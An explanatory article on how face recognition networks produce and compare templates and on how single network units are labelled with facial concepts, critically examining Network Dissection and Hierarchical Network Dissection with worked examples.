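# What labelling single units with facial concepts reveals about face recognition networks

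## Face recognition networks and their units

A face recognition network is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. It learns to do this from millions of labelled photographs. Software then compares the lists from two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) lists authentication, banking and border control among the uses. To understand these networks, researchers sometimes name individual components after something visible in a face, such as "eyeglasses" or "cheek raiser". Researchers disagree about what such a name establishes about how the network recognises people.

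### From photograph to template

A detector first finds the face in the photograph. Software then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), whose recipe many later systems follow, used five facial points for this alignment and cropped the picture to 112 by 112 pixels. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), an earlier Google system, cropped tightly around the face and only shifted and scaled it.

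The crop enters the network as a grid of pixels with three colour values each. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over this grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, and another step usually sets negative results to zero. The results for one filter, laid out by position, form an activation map. A filter and its map together are called a channel. Each later layer takes the previous layer's maps as input.

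One of the networks of Schroff and colleagues takes an input image of 220 by 220 pixels. Its first layer produces 64 maps of 110 by 110 positions, and its convolutional part ends with 256 maps of only 7 by 7. Each position in these last maps depends on a large part of the face, so the maps still record where something occurred, but only coarsely.

After that the layout disappears. The network passes all 12,544 remaining numbers (7 × 7 × 256) through fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, and ends with a vector of 128 numbers. Deng and colleagues end with 512. This final vector is the template. (Papers on some benchmarks also use "template" for a set of photographs of one person, whose vectors they average. For the study of single units it is the vector that matters.)

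### Comparing two templates

Most current systems compare templates by the cosine of the angle between them. For templates $z_p$ and $z_q$, Kim, Jain and Liu (2022), in *AdaFace*, give the usual formula:

$$\cos(z_p, z_q) = \frac{z_p \cdot z_q}{\|z_p\|\,\|z_q\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Suppose templates had three numbers instead of 512, and photograph A gave (2, 1, 2), photograph B (1, 2, 2) and photograph C (2, 1, −2). Each of these vectors has length 3. For A and B the cosine is (2 + 2 + 4)/9, or about 0.89. For A and C it is (4 + 1 − 4)/9, or about 0.11. With a threshold of 0.4, the system accepts A and B as the same person and rejects A and C. Doubling every number in B would not change its cosine with A, because the formula divides by B's length, which would also double.

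Schroff and colleagues compared templates by squared distance instead of cosine. When all templates have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so the two measures are interchangeable. The threshold of 1.1 in one of their illustrations corresponds to a cosine of 0.45.

The system makes two kinds of error at any threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs of different people that it accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of pairs of the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so either figure means little without the other. Testers therefore fix the FMR, often at a very low level. For example, the vendor ROC (2025) reports its FNMR in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's border-control tests at an FMR of one in a million. An experiment that removes a unit and then measures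 recognition can miss damage at a lax threshold that would show at a strict one.

### How training shapes the template

Face recognition networks are most commonly trained to classify people. One training set that Deng and colleagues used holds 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. During training, an extra layer holds one vector for each person. The network computes the cosine between a photograph's template and each vector, and training adjusts the weights so that the right person's vector is closest. Each vector ends up acting as the centre of that person's templates.

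Plain classification separates the people in the training set, but it leaves the templates of one person rather scattered, and a system in use mostly meets people who were not in that set. Deng and colleagues therefore made the task artificially harder by adding a margin $m$ to the angle between a template and its correct centre:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

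Here $L$ is the loss that training reduces, $\theta_y$ is the angle to the correct person's centre, the other $\theta_j$ are the angles to everyone else's, and $s$ is a scaling factor, which they set to 64. They chose a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. A template 60 degrees from its centre has a true cosine of 0.5, but the loss is computed as if the angle were about 89 degrees and the cosine 0.02. Training can make up the difference only by moving the template closer to its centre. In their experiments, the typical angle between a template and its centre fell from around 90 degrees at the start of training to around 30 at the end. After training, they discard the centres and keep only the part of the network that produces templates, which also works on people who were not in the training data.

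Other losses change the form of the margin. CosFace subtracts a constant from the cosine itself. Kim and colleagues made the margin depend on image quality. If a face is too blurred to identify, a network can lower its loss only by learning incidental cues such as clothing colour or image resolution. Their method therefore gives hard examples less weight when image quality is low and more when it is high.

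Schroff and colleagues had trained without classes at all, by triplets. Each triplet contains an anchor photograph $a$, a positive $p$ of the same person and a negative $n$ of someone else, and the loss is zero once

$$\|f(a) - f(p)\|^2 + 0.2 < \|f(a) - f(n)\|^2$$

where $f$ gives the template. Most triplets satisfy this early on and contribute nothing, while the very hardest negatives can make training collapse to an all-zero output. Schroff and colleagues therefore favoured negatives that lay farther from the anchor than the positive did, but by less than the margin. The number of possible triplets explodes with the size of the dataset, which Deng and colleagues gave as a reason to prefer classification. They also found a triplet loss less effective than a margin between templates and centres.

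None of these losses contains a term for glasses, beards or smiles. Training uses only identity labels, so any response a unit develops to such features is learned without labels for them.

### Backbones in use

The backbone is the stack of layers that does most of the computation between crop and template. In *LVFace* (2025), You, Li and colleagues described face recognition as still mostly convolutional, although transformers had taken over much of the rest of computer vision. The usual convolutional backbone is a ResNet of 50, 100 or 200 layers, often in a modified form called iResNet.

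A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the crop into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and combines information across tokens from the whole face through a mechanism called attention. A crop 112 pixels on each side with patches 8 pixels wide would yield 196 tokens. According to You and colleagues, face recognition versions usually join all the final tokens end to end and pass them through a small network that outputs the template. A Swin transformer confines attention to local windows of the image, which makes it somewhat more like a convolutional network.

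Recent research uses all of these. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) studied an iResNet-50, an iResNet-100, a ViT and a Swin transformer. *TransFIRA* (2025) pairs a Swin transformer with an iResNet-50. The differences in accuracy are small. In the comparison by You and colleagues on IJB-C, a benchmark of photographs and video frames, their best ViT had an FNMR of 2.75% at an FMR of one in 100,000, against 2.90% for a strong 200-layer ResNet trained on the same data. A medium-sized ViT trained without their special schedule did worse than a ResNet of similar computational cost. Findings about convolutional channels are therefore still relevant to systems in use, but they would need to be checked before being applied to transformers.

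### Units and directions

A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, or one coordinate of a layer's output vector. A channel has a map, which a researcher can lay over the photograph to check whether the strong responses fall on the glasses. A template coordinate gives one number for the whole face, so a researcher can find out which photographs make it high but has no map to show which part of the face was responsible. In a transformer, one coordinate of the token vectors has a value for every patch, which gives a coarse map until the last step merges the tokens.

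Papers differ in what they count as a unit. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* counts every position in every map separately, which gives 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units in a layer with 256 channels. The roughly 250 face-selective units it reports are therefore about 0.6% of the layer, but a reader who took "unit" to mean "channel" would conclude that nearly the whole layer responds to faces. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects* calls the channels "neurons" and uses "units" for the positions within a map. Comparing numbers of selective units across papers therefore requires checking what each paper counts.

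The activations of a layer with 512 units are a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space gives each unit a weight, and the value along it is the weighted sum of the units' activations. A unit's own axis is the direction that gives that unit weight 1 and all the others weight 0. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that learn a large dictionary of directions, which could also be named and need not line up with any unit.

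### Decodable, selective, used

Researchers mostly name network units after facial attributes or action units. A facial attribute is a nameable property of a face or its appearance, such as a beard, glasses or apparent age. An action unit (AU) is a coded movement of the facial muscles, not a unit in the network. For example, AU-12, the lip corner puller, is active in a smile.

A researcher can show that a property such as "wears glasses" is decodable by training a simple classifier to predict it from the network's activations. Many such results exist, and they surprised people because both kinds of training teach the network to represent pictures of one person similarly, with or without glasses, smiling or not. In their review *Face Recognition by Humans and Machines*, O'Toole and Castillo (2021) concluded that identity-trained networks retain information about expression, demographics, viewpoint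 and lighting. Another review, *The State of Modeling Face Processing in Humans with Deep Learning*, also reports that these networks retain information about expression.

A classifier can decode an attribute from a network's units even when no single unit encodes it. For example, two units might have the values (3, 2) and (6, 5) for two smiling faces, and (2, 3) and (5, 6) for two neutral ones. The first value minus the second is positive for both smiling faces and negative for both neutral ones, so a classifier can decode smiling perfectly, but no threshold on either unit alone separates the two groups. Smiling corresponds to a direction in the space of the two units, and labelling either unit "smile" would be wrong. O'Toole and Castillo think this is the general case, and hold that high-level face representations cannot readily be described in terms of interpretable features. *FaceMINT*,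 by Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, likewise describes single template entries as mixtures of several factors, though more as a premise than a finding.

A unit is selective for a property if its response is reliably different when that property is present. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* looked for units selective for identity by presenting 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to a version of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, that had been trained on faces. It found such units, but a result like this doesn't show that recognition depends on their responses.

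Ablation means intervening to remove a unit, usually by setting it to zero, and measuring what changes. In the example with three photographs, zeroing the third coordinate lowers the cosine between A and B only from 0.89 to 0.80, but raises the cosine between A and C from 0.11 to 1.00, so the system now accepts two different people as the same person. This shows that the third coordinate mattered, and the test doesn't require the coordinate to have a name.

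A property can also be present in a template and make no difference to a match. Kim and colleagues found that the length of a template before normalisation tracks picture quality, with a correlation of about 0.52 to an automatic quality score. The cosine formula divides length out, so a comparison of two single photographs cannot depend on it, although Kim and colleagues do use length when they merge several video frames. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) report a less clear-cut case in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*. They gave six commercial systems pairs of images in which they had altered one image to look like a different sex or race. The systems declared matches that people would not, and the most accurate systems declared the most such matches. Apparent sex therefore seems to weigh less in these decisions than its decodability in other networks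 might suggest. But Hancock and colleagues could not look inside the commercial systems, so any gap between the information present in those systems and the information they use is an inference.

Labelling a unit "eyeglasses" is a claim that it responds selectively to eyeglasses, and readers can easily infer that the network also uses that response. Researchers disagree about how much a label can justify either conclusion. Some hold that single units detect facial concepts. Others hold that the information is spread over so many units that naming one is misleading, and a third group would label learned sparse features instead. All three groups can accept that the information is decodable, so more decoding results will not settle the disagreement.

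## How single units are given facial labels

To label a unit, a researcher compares its responses with a concept dictionary, a fixed set of named concepts with example images. The researcher runs the images through the network, records where and how strongly the unit responds, and names the unit after the concept that fits best. Fit can be measured in several ways, and the choice affects how many units get a label and which label they get. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this procedure for networks that recognise objects and scenes. *Interpreting Face Inference Models Using Hierarchical Network Dissection* (Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas, 2022) adapted it to faces.

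### Network Dissection

In earlier work, people labelled each unit by hand, looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly and writing a short description of what they had in common. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same method, that labelling by hand doesn't scale to networks as large as ResNet.

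Network Dissection replaces the human describers with a dictionary called Broden, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing image collections. It has 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, masks mark the pixels that show the concept, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. One pixel can belong to several concepts. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

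The procedure takes one convolutional channel at a time and needs no further training. It runs every dictionary image through the network, then sets the unit's threshold at the activation level that only 0.5% of its values exceed, counting every position in every image. For example, if the unit's maps have 7 by 7 positions and the dictionary has 10,000 images, the unit has 490,000 values, and 2,450 of them exceed the threshold. These could come from about a quarter of the images, with one value each, or from far fewer images with many values each. Because each unit has its own threshold, a unit whose activations are all small is at no disadvantage.

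The maps are much coarser than the masks. Software therefore enlarges each map to the size of the mask, filling in values between positions by interpolation, and keeps the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. Bau and colleagues treat the resulting region as a candidate outline for every concept in the dictionary. They score each pairing by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area:

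$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_u(x)$ is the region that unit $u$ marks in image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the mask of concept $c$, and the bars denote the number of pixels. The formula sums over many images before dividing, so it gives one score for the whole dictionary rather than an average of per-image scores.

False alarms and misses both lower the IoU between a unit and a concept, as an example with glasses shows. In the first photograph, the glasses cover 1,500 pixels and the unit marks 600, of which 400 lie on the glasses. The combined area is 1,700 pixels, so the IoU is 400/1,700, or 0.24. In the second, the person wears no glasses but the unit still marks 300 pixels. This adds 300 pixels to the combined area and nothing to the overlap, so the IoU over both photographs falls to 0.20. In the third, the person wears glasses that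 cover 1,500 pixels but the unit marks nothing. The combined area grows to 3,500 pixels, and the IoU over all three photographs falls to 0.11.

Some scores, unlike IoU, do not penalise a label for being too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives a toy example of a unit that responds to pets and nothing else. Recall, as that paper uses the term, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", because everything that activates the unit is an animal as well as a pet. IoU is perfect only for "pet", because "animal" also includes animals that do not activate the unit.

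Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest IoU. This cut-off is low, since two regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.04 when they share less than 8% of their area. On the project page, ten example units from a late layer of a ResNet have IoUs between 0.087 and 0.293, which for regions of equal size means sharing between 16% and 45% of their area. With maps this coarse, IoUs will always fall somewhat short of 1, and a unit that marks only the wheels of a train will have a modest IoU with "train".

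Bau and colleagues defend the IoU cut-off of 0.04 on the grounds that changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. That is a good reason to trust the cut-off for comparing networks, which was their aim. They counted the different concepts detected by at least one unit in each layer, and used the same count to compare a layer with rotated versions of itself. But a stable ranking doesn't show that the label is right for a particular unit with an IoU of 0.05, and most interest in facial labels concerns particular units.

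The label also has to come from the dictionary. Zhou and colleagues describe a unit that human raters labelled "windows" and the procedure labelled "chequered". In another case, the procedure chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". A unit that responds to something missing from the dictionary may get no label, or the name of something that often appears in the same place.

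### Where the procedure falls short on faces

Teotia and colleagues give two reasons why Network Dissection does not transfer directly to faces. The first is that facial concepts share locations. In a street scene, a car and a tree usually occupy different pixels, so a unit that marks one will overlap little with the other. But a nose and a pointy nose occupy the same pixels, as do pale cheeks and rosy cheeks. It is therefore hard to tell from the masks which of these concepts a unit responds to, and differences in IoU come mostly from which photographs carry which label.

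Several concepts can easily have similar IoUs for the same unit, and Network Dissection keeps only the concept with the highest. Teotia and colleagues argue that a researcher can't dismiss a close runner-up without examining how strongly the unit responds to photographs with each concept.

Their second reason is that some facial concepts have no particular location. Apparent age, for example, shows in the skin, the hair and the shape of the face. Broden gives scenes masks that cover the whole image, but arithmetic shows that doing the same for these facial concepts would not make them fit Network Dissection.

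Suppose half of the photographs in a dictionary show men, and the mask for "male" covers each of these entirely. The mask then covers 50% of all pixels, while the threshold limits the unit to marking about 0.5%. Even if every pixel that the unit marks is in a photograph of a man, the IoU is only 0.5/50, or 0.01, which is well below the cut-off of 0.04. A unit that responds equally to men and women would have an IoU of about 0.005. A researcher could set the cut-off between these two figures, but that would be far too low for noses and glasses. This problem doesn't arise for scenes because Broden has 468 of them, so a typical scene covers a much smaller share of the images.

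### The Face Dictionary

Teotia and colleagues first compiled a Face Dictionary of 50 facial concepts, 12 global and 38 local. Its photographs come from three existing datasets. EmotioNet is a large collection of facial expressions labelled with action units, UTKFace has labels for age, gender and ethnicity, and CelebA has celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as beards, glasses and smiles.

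The global concepts are subgroups of four broader properties, including apparent age, apparent gender and skin tone. Teotia and colleagues divide gender into only "male" and "female" because they lacked labels for anything else. The local concepts are parts of the face such as a cheek, facial attributes such as "5 o'Clock Shadow" (light stubble), and action units. Each local concept belongs to a region of the face and, later in the procedure, competes only with others from that region.

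The source datasets do not outline each concept pixel by pixel, so Teotia and colleagues estimated the masks by locating landmarks on each face (standard points such as the corners of the eyes) and placing ellipses around them. An ellipse marks roughly where a concept should appear but doesn't follow the edge of a patch of stubble or a pair of glasses, and any error in its size or position affects the IoU. Most masks in Broden, by contrast, follow the concept itself.

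They ran the procedure on six networks: one each for estimating age, gender and beauty, one for classifying smiles, and two for face recognition. They concentrated on the later layers because earlier work had found high-level concepts mainly there, and because early layers have very detailed maps and localise such concepts poorly. The smile network was trained on CelebA photographs, and they made sure that none of its training images were also in the dictionary.

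Fifty concepts leave out much of what varies between faces, and Teotia and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how many units they can label. Some methods now work without a fixed list. In their review of related work, Todorov and colleagues describe MAIA, which uses vision-language models to repeatedly propose and test descriptions of a unit. They note, however, that such methods target general images and that little such work exists for face recognition.

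### Stage I: concepts without a location

Hierarchical Network Dissection has three stages. The first handles the global concepts and uses no masks. For each photograph $x$, software takes the maximum of the unit's activation map, $a(x)$. It also ranks the photographs by this maximum, which gives each photograph a rank $r(x)$. Ranks have to run from the weakest response to the strongest, since otherwise the two numbers would work against each other. The score of a subgroup $s$ is the average of rank times maximum activation over its $n_s$ photographs:

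$$CS_s = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{x \in s} r(x)\,a(x)$$

Dividing by the sum of the scores of all subgroups in the same group $G$ turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$P_s = \frac{CS_s}{\sum_{t \in G} CS_t}$$

Suppose three photographs of men have maximum activations of 2, 4 and 6, and three of women have 1, 3 and 5, so that each photograph's rank equals its activation. Multiplying each activation by its rank gives 4, 16 and 36 for the men, which average 18.7, and 1, 9 and 25 for the women, which average 11.7. The share for "male" is therefore 18.7/30.3, or 0.62, and the share for "female" is 0.38.

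Multiplying by rank increases the contrast. The average activations in this example are 4 and 3, which would have given "male" a share of 0.57 without the ranks. The effect is larger when a unit's activations are all similar. If every photograph of a man produced a slightly stronger response than every photograph of a woman, the averages would give "male" a share close to 0.5, but the ranks would raise it to about 0.75.

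Teotia and colleagues call $P_s$ a probability, but it is one only in the sense that the shares are positive and add up to 1. A share of 0.62 for "male" does not mean that a photograph that activates the unit has a 62% chance of showing a man. The share also does not depend on how active the unit is overall, because multiplying all its activations by ten would multiply every score by ten and leave the shares unchanged.

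For a property with two subgroups, a unit counts as biased towards one of them if that subgroup's share exceeds 0.55. The favoured subgroup therefore needs an average score only about 1.22 times the other's (0.55/0.45). With four subgroups, the cut-off is 0.30. The other three then average 0.233 each (0.70/3), so the favoured subgroup needs about 1.29 times the average of the rest.

Suppose two subgroups have equal numbers of photographs, and the activations are so similar that rank decides the score. Let $q$ be the fraction of mixed pairs, one photograph from each subgroup, in which the favoured subgroup's photograph produces the stronger response. With many photographs, the favoured subgroup's share is then $0.25 + q/2$. The 0.55 needed for a label requires $q$ to be 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a unit with no preference. A unit can therefore be labelled "male" even though a photograph of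 a woman produces the stronger response in 40% of the mixed pairs. In the example with six photographs, "male" passes with a share of 0.62, although a photograph of a woman produces the unit's second-highest activation.

A difference of this size may well be real when a dictionary has many photographs, and Teotia and colleagues mostly use Stage I to look for bias, where even a slight bias across many units is worth knowing about. But calling a unit "biased towards male" in this sense is a much weaker claim than saying it "detects men", and the count of units that pass Stage I includes slightly biased units as well as strongly biased ones. Teotia and colleagues later use the same formula and 0.55 cut-off to compare responses to colour and greyscale photographs.

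Under the rule for four subgroups, a unit can also qualify for three subgroup labels at once, for example with shares of 0.31, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.07. If the property were age, describing such a unit as responding weakly to the fourth age group would be more natural than giving it three labels.

### Stages II and III: region first, then concept

In Stage II, Teotia and colleagues measure the unit's IoU with the local concepts, much as in Network Dissection, and use the result to pair the unit with a region of the face, such as the eyes or cheeks. This step needs activation maps, so it can't be applied to a template coordinate, although Stage I could be, because it uses only one number per photograph.

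Stage III determines which of the region's concepts the unit gets. Software collects the photographs that show at least one of these concepts and scores each concept as in Stage I, by averaging rank times maximum activation. Unlike in Stage I, one photograph can count towards several concepts, because a person belongs to only one age group but can have both stubble and high cheekbones. The averages therefore draw on many of the same photographs and tend to be close together.

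To separate them, Teotia and colleagues multiply the score of each concept $k$ by its IoU from Stage II:

$$CS_k \leftarrow CS_k \times \mathrm{IoU}_k$$

They then convert the scores into shares as before, so that the shares within the region add up to 1. They label the unit with every concept whose share exceeds $1.5/K$, where $K$ is the number of concepts in the region. This threshold is one and a half times the average share.

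Multiplying by IoU can change the result considerably. For example, a region might have three concepts with scores of 10, 9 and 8. Their shares are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so none reaches the cut-off of 0.5. If their IoUs are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the scaled scores are 2.0, 0.9 and 0.4, and the shares become 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12. The first concept now passes, almost entirely because of its IoU. When the unscaled scores are close, Stage III mostly reproduces the order that Network Dissection would have given. It changes that order only if the unit responds much more strongly to photographs with one concept than to photographs with another.

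The IoU depends on where the unit responds, but the maximum activation can come from anywhere in the photograph. If people with rosy cheeks also tend to wear lipstick, a strong response to lipstick would raise the score for "Rosy Cheeks". Scaling by IoU limits this effect, since a unit that responds only around the mouth will overlap little with the cheeks. A unit that responds across both areas could still have its score raised by lipstick.

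### How lenient the cut-offs are

The cut-offs are easier to compare when each is expressed as the score a concept needs relative to the average of its competitors. The last two rows give the local rule for regions with six concepts and regions with eight.

| Concepts in competition | Equal share | Cut-off | Score needed, relative to the average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 global subgroups | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.22 times |
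| 4 global subgroups | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.29 times |
| 6 local concepts | 0.167 | 0.25 | 1.67 times |
| 8 local concepts | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 1.62 times |

Teotia and colleagues say the local rule is stricter because scaling by IoU spreads the local scores out, while the global scores are not scaled and stay closer together. They chose a cut-off of 1.5 times the average because many of the local shares lay around that value when plotted for each region of the face. They also wanted a unit to be able to carry more than one label, since neighbouring concepts look alike and a unit may not distinguish between them. A higher cut-off, such as three times the average, would rarely have allowed this.

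This argument is sensible for a tool meant to list everything a unit might respond to, but it is less helpful for someone who wants to know whether a particular label is right. A cut-off placed where many of the observed values lie will separate units that are nearly alike, and it doesn't come with an estimate of how many units would pass by chance. One could estimate this by shuffling the labels among the photographs, repeating the three stages and counting the labels that remain.

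The rules also affect comparisons between the two procedures. Network Dissection gives a unit at most one label. Under the hierarchical rules, a unit in a region of eight concepts can have up to five local labels, since five shares just above 0.1875 add up to less than 1, and it can also have several global labels. Teotia and colleagues label more units this way than with Network Dissection, but they say the comparison of coverage is not strictly fair because the older procedure cannot assign global concepts.

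### Two labels for unit 142

Unit 142 of the gender network shows how the stages interact. The network is a ResNet-50 that Teotia and colleagues trained to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, and the unit is in its second-to-last convolutional layer. These are its figures for two concepts from the cheek region:

| Concept | IoU | Share after Stage III |
|---|---|---|
| 5 o'Clock Shadow | 0.1914 | 0.1884 |
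| Rosy Cheeks | 0.1109 | 0.2276 |

Network Dissection would label this unit "5 o'Clock Shadow" because that concept has the highest IoU. Teotia and colleagues agree, from the photographs, that the unit locates the stubble well. But "Rosy Cheeks" has the larger share after Stage III, so they conclude that a label based on IoU alone describes the unit incompletely.

The reversal comes from the unscaled scores. Each share is proportional to the unscaled score times the IoU, so dividing the share by the IoU gives the relative size of the unscaled score. This is 0.2276/0.1109, or 2.05, for "Rosy Cheeks" and 0.1884/0.1914, or 0.98, for "5 o'Clock Shadow", so the unscaled score for "Rosy Cheeks" was about 2.1 times as high. The unit's marked region fits the area of the stubble better, but its responses are considerably stronger on photographs of people with rosy cheeks. The two procedures disagree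 because they measure different things, and each result is correct under its own procedure's rules.

Whether the unit gets both labels or neither depends on $K$, which Teotia and colleagues do not state for the cheek region. Their diagram of the dictionary lists a total of six attributes and action units for that region, plus the left and right cheeks as parts. If the parts count, $K$ is 8 and the cut-off is 0.1875, so both labels pass, though "5 o'Clock Shadow" passes by only 0.0009. If the parts don't count, $K$ is 6 and the cut-off is 0.25, so the unit gets neither label.

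The totals in the diagram suggest that $K$ is 8. Across all regions, the diagram shows 28 attributes and action units plus nine parts, for a total of 37 local concepts. That is one short of the 38 that Teotia and colleagues report, but much closer than the 28 that would remain without the parts. If the missing concept belonged to the cheek region, $K$ would be 9, the cut-off would be 0.167, and both labels would pass more easily. Teotia and colleagues also present the unit as an example of one that pairs with more than one concept, which fits this reading.

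Even with $K$ at 8, the label "5 o'Clock Shadow" barely passes the cut-off. If the other concepts' scores stayed the same, an IoU of 0.190 instead of 0.1914 would put its share below the cut-off. The masks are ellipses around estimated landmarks, so a slightly different ellipse could remove the label without any change in the network. "Rosy Cheeks" passes by a wider margin, with a share about 21% above the cut-off.

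Stubble is mostly a male attribute, while Teotia and colleagues describe rosy cheeks as mostly present in female faces. Someone who saw only one of the two labels might also suppose that the unit helps the network to recognise men or women, depending on the label. Neither the IoU nor the share shows how the unit affects the network's decision, because both are calculated from the unit's responses alone.

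## The case for single units as facial concept detectors

Researchers who label single units argue that a network can learn facial concepts without being given labels for them. Teotia and colleagues trained one network only to estimate ages and another only to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. Neither network received labels for beards or cheeks, yet many of their units respond to photographs that show these features, in the regions where they appear. On this view, training has turned such a unit into a detector, presumably because the concept helps with the task. A histogram of the labels in a layer would then summarise what the network has learned, including concepts its designers never meant it to learn.

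The view that single units detect concepts comes from work on objects and scenes, where Bau and colleagues give single ResNet channels labels such as "house", "dog" and "airplane". For faces, the main evidence is a dissection of six networks and two studies of how well a single unit predicts an attribute.

### Six networks compared

These are the networks that Teotia and colleagues dissected, with the layer behind each main histogram:

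| Task | Training data | Architecture | Layer | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | IMDB-WIKI | ResNet-50 | Block 4, layer 2, first convolution | mean error of 6.6 years |
| Gender | IMDB-WIKI | ResNet-50 | Block 4, layer 2, first convolution | 90.8% correct |
| Smile | CelebA | ResNet-50 | Block 4, layer 2, first convolution | 91.2% correct |
| Recognition ("FairFace") | FairFace | ResNet-50 | Block 4, layer 2, first convolution | 86.8% correct |
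| Recognition ("FaceNet") | VGGFace2 | Inception-ResNet-v1 | Block 8, branch 1, third convolution | 99.6% correct |
| Beauty | SCUT-FBP5500 | ResNet-18 | Block 4, layer 1, first convolution | mean squared error of 0.137 |

The network called FaceNet here is an Inception-ResNet trained on the VGGFace2 dataset, not the network that Schroff and colleagues built. Its accuracy was measured on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an older benchmark of celebrity and news photographs. The beauty network predicts ratings that volunteers gave on a scale from 1 to 5.

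The age, gender and smile networks share an architecture, and the histograms come from the same layer, but the networks' labels differ. In the age network, most units' labels skew towards one age group or another. The gender network has similar numbers of "male" and "female" units. If the labels came only from the dictionary and the cut-offs, the three histograms should look much alike, so their differences are good evidence that the labels reflect something about training. Teotia and colleagues also found that the labels shifted when they deliberately biased the training data.

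FaceNet had the widest range of concepts. It was the only network with units for a large majority of the local concepts, and many of its units were biased towards subgroups of all four global properties. Teotia and colleagues suggest that training on millions of photographs may have built the dataset's skews into the network. A simpler possibility is that age, sex and skin tone help to tell people apart, so they would be useful for recognition even if the training data were balanced.

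Action units were prominent only in the beauty network, where they were the most common type of label. Teotia and colleagues link this to the role of expression in judgements of attractiveness. That is plausible, but the beauty network also has a smaller architecture than the others and a dataset of only 5,500 photographs, so its task may not fully explain the result.

Some features of the histograms probably have little to do with what the networks learned. In every network except the beauty network, more units were assigned to the cheeks than to any other region. This may reflect the large size of the cheek masks, since Teotia and colleagues acknowledge that both dissection procedures favour concepts with large areas and find few in the nose. It is therefore safer to compare the same bar across networks than different bars within one network.

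### How many units get a label

Coverage is the share of a layer's units that receive at least one label. Teotia and colleagues measured it in all convolutional layers of the last two blocks of each ResNet and in the late blocks of FaceNet. They report roughly 70 to 80% for most networks with their own procedure, and 50 to 60% with plain Network Dissection. Coverage was about as high in the middle layers as in the deepest ones, which they take as a sign that the middle layers already represent the concepts well.

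The claim about "most networks" applies to three of the six, the age, gender and smile networks, none of which recognises people. Teotia and colleagues treat FaceNet as an exception because of its unusually rich labels, and the FairFace and beauty networks rarely reached 50% in any layer.

The two ranges are also not directly comparable, because only the hierarchical procedure gives global labels, and a slight leaning is enough for a unit to get one. If each of the four global properties gave a label to 30% of units, independently of the others, 76% of units would have at least one global label (1 − 0.7⁴), even without counting labels for features such as noses or glasses.

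The rules for local concepts also differ, so a fair comparison would count only units with a local label and apply the same minimum IoU under both procedures. Without that comparison, we can't conclude that the extra 20 percentage points or so are facial detectors that Network Dissection missed. The 50 to 60% figure is more relevant for readers who think of a unit as a detector for glasses or stubble. It is still a large share of a layer, though it depends on a low cut-off.

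### The smile network

The smile network provides the best support for using the histogram as a summary. Most of its units leaned towards one gender, although Teotia and colleagues had expected no connection between smiling and gender. The local labels fitted this result, since most units favoured "No Beard" and "Rosy Cheeks", which are more common in photographs of women. The researchers then checked the training data and found that 60% of the smiling faces were women. They concluded that the network had picked up this imbalance during training and used it to learn faster.

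It is impressive that the labels led to a fact about the data that nobody had been looking for. But the 60/40 split explains less than it seems to. CelebA as a whole is about 58% female, according to figures in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024), so the smiling faces were barely more female than the dataset as a whole. A network can use gender as a clue to smiling only if the smiling and unsmiling faces have different splits, and Teotia and colleagues give the split only for the smiling ones.

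The women probably smiled somewhat more often than the men. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that women make up 65% of the smiling faces in a collection labelled with CelebA's attributes. If that collection is CelebA, this figure and those of Zhang and colleagues together imply that about 54% of the women and 40% of the men smile. Guessing "smiling" for every woman and "not smiling" for every man would then be right about 56% of the time. The smile network was right 91.2% of the time, so most of its success must come from something other than telling women from men.

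The same correlation could produce gender labels in a network whose units do not respond to gender. Suppose that women and men in the dictionary smile at these rates, and that a unit responds equally strongly to every smiling face and not at all to other faces. Its average scores for women and men would be in the ratio 54 to 40, which gives "female" a share of 0.57. That is above the cut-off of 0.55, so the procedure would label a pure smile detector "female". Relabelling the network with photographs in which men and women smile equally often would test this explanation.

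The local labels have a similar problem. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) grouped CelebA's attributes by how they correlate, and smiling fell into the same cluster as high cheekbones, heavy makeup, lipstick and youth. Smiling also changes the cheeks and the area around the mouth, where "Rosy Cheeks" and "No Beard" would be located. A unit that tracks the shape of a smile could therefore get either label.

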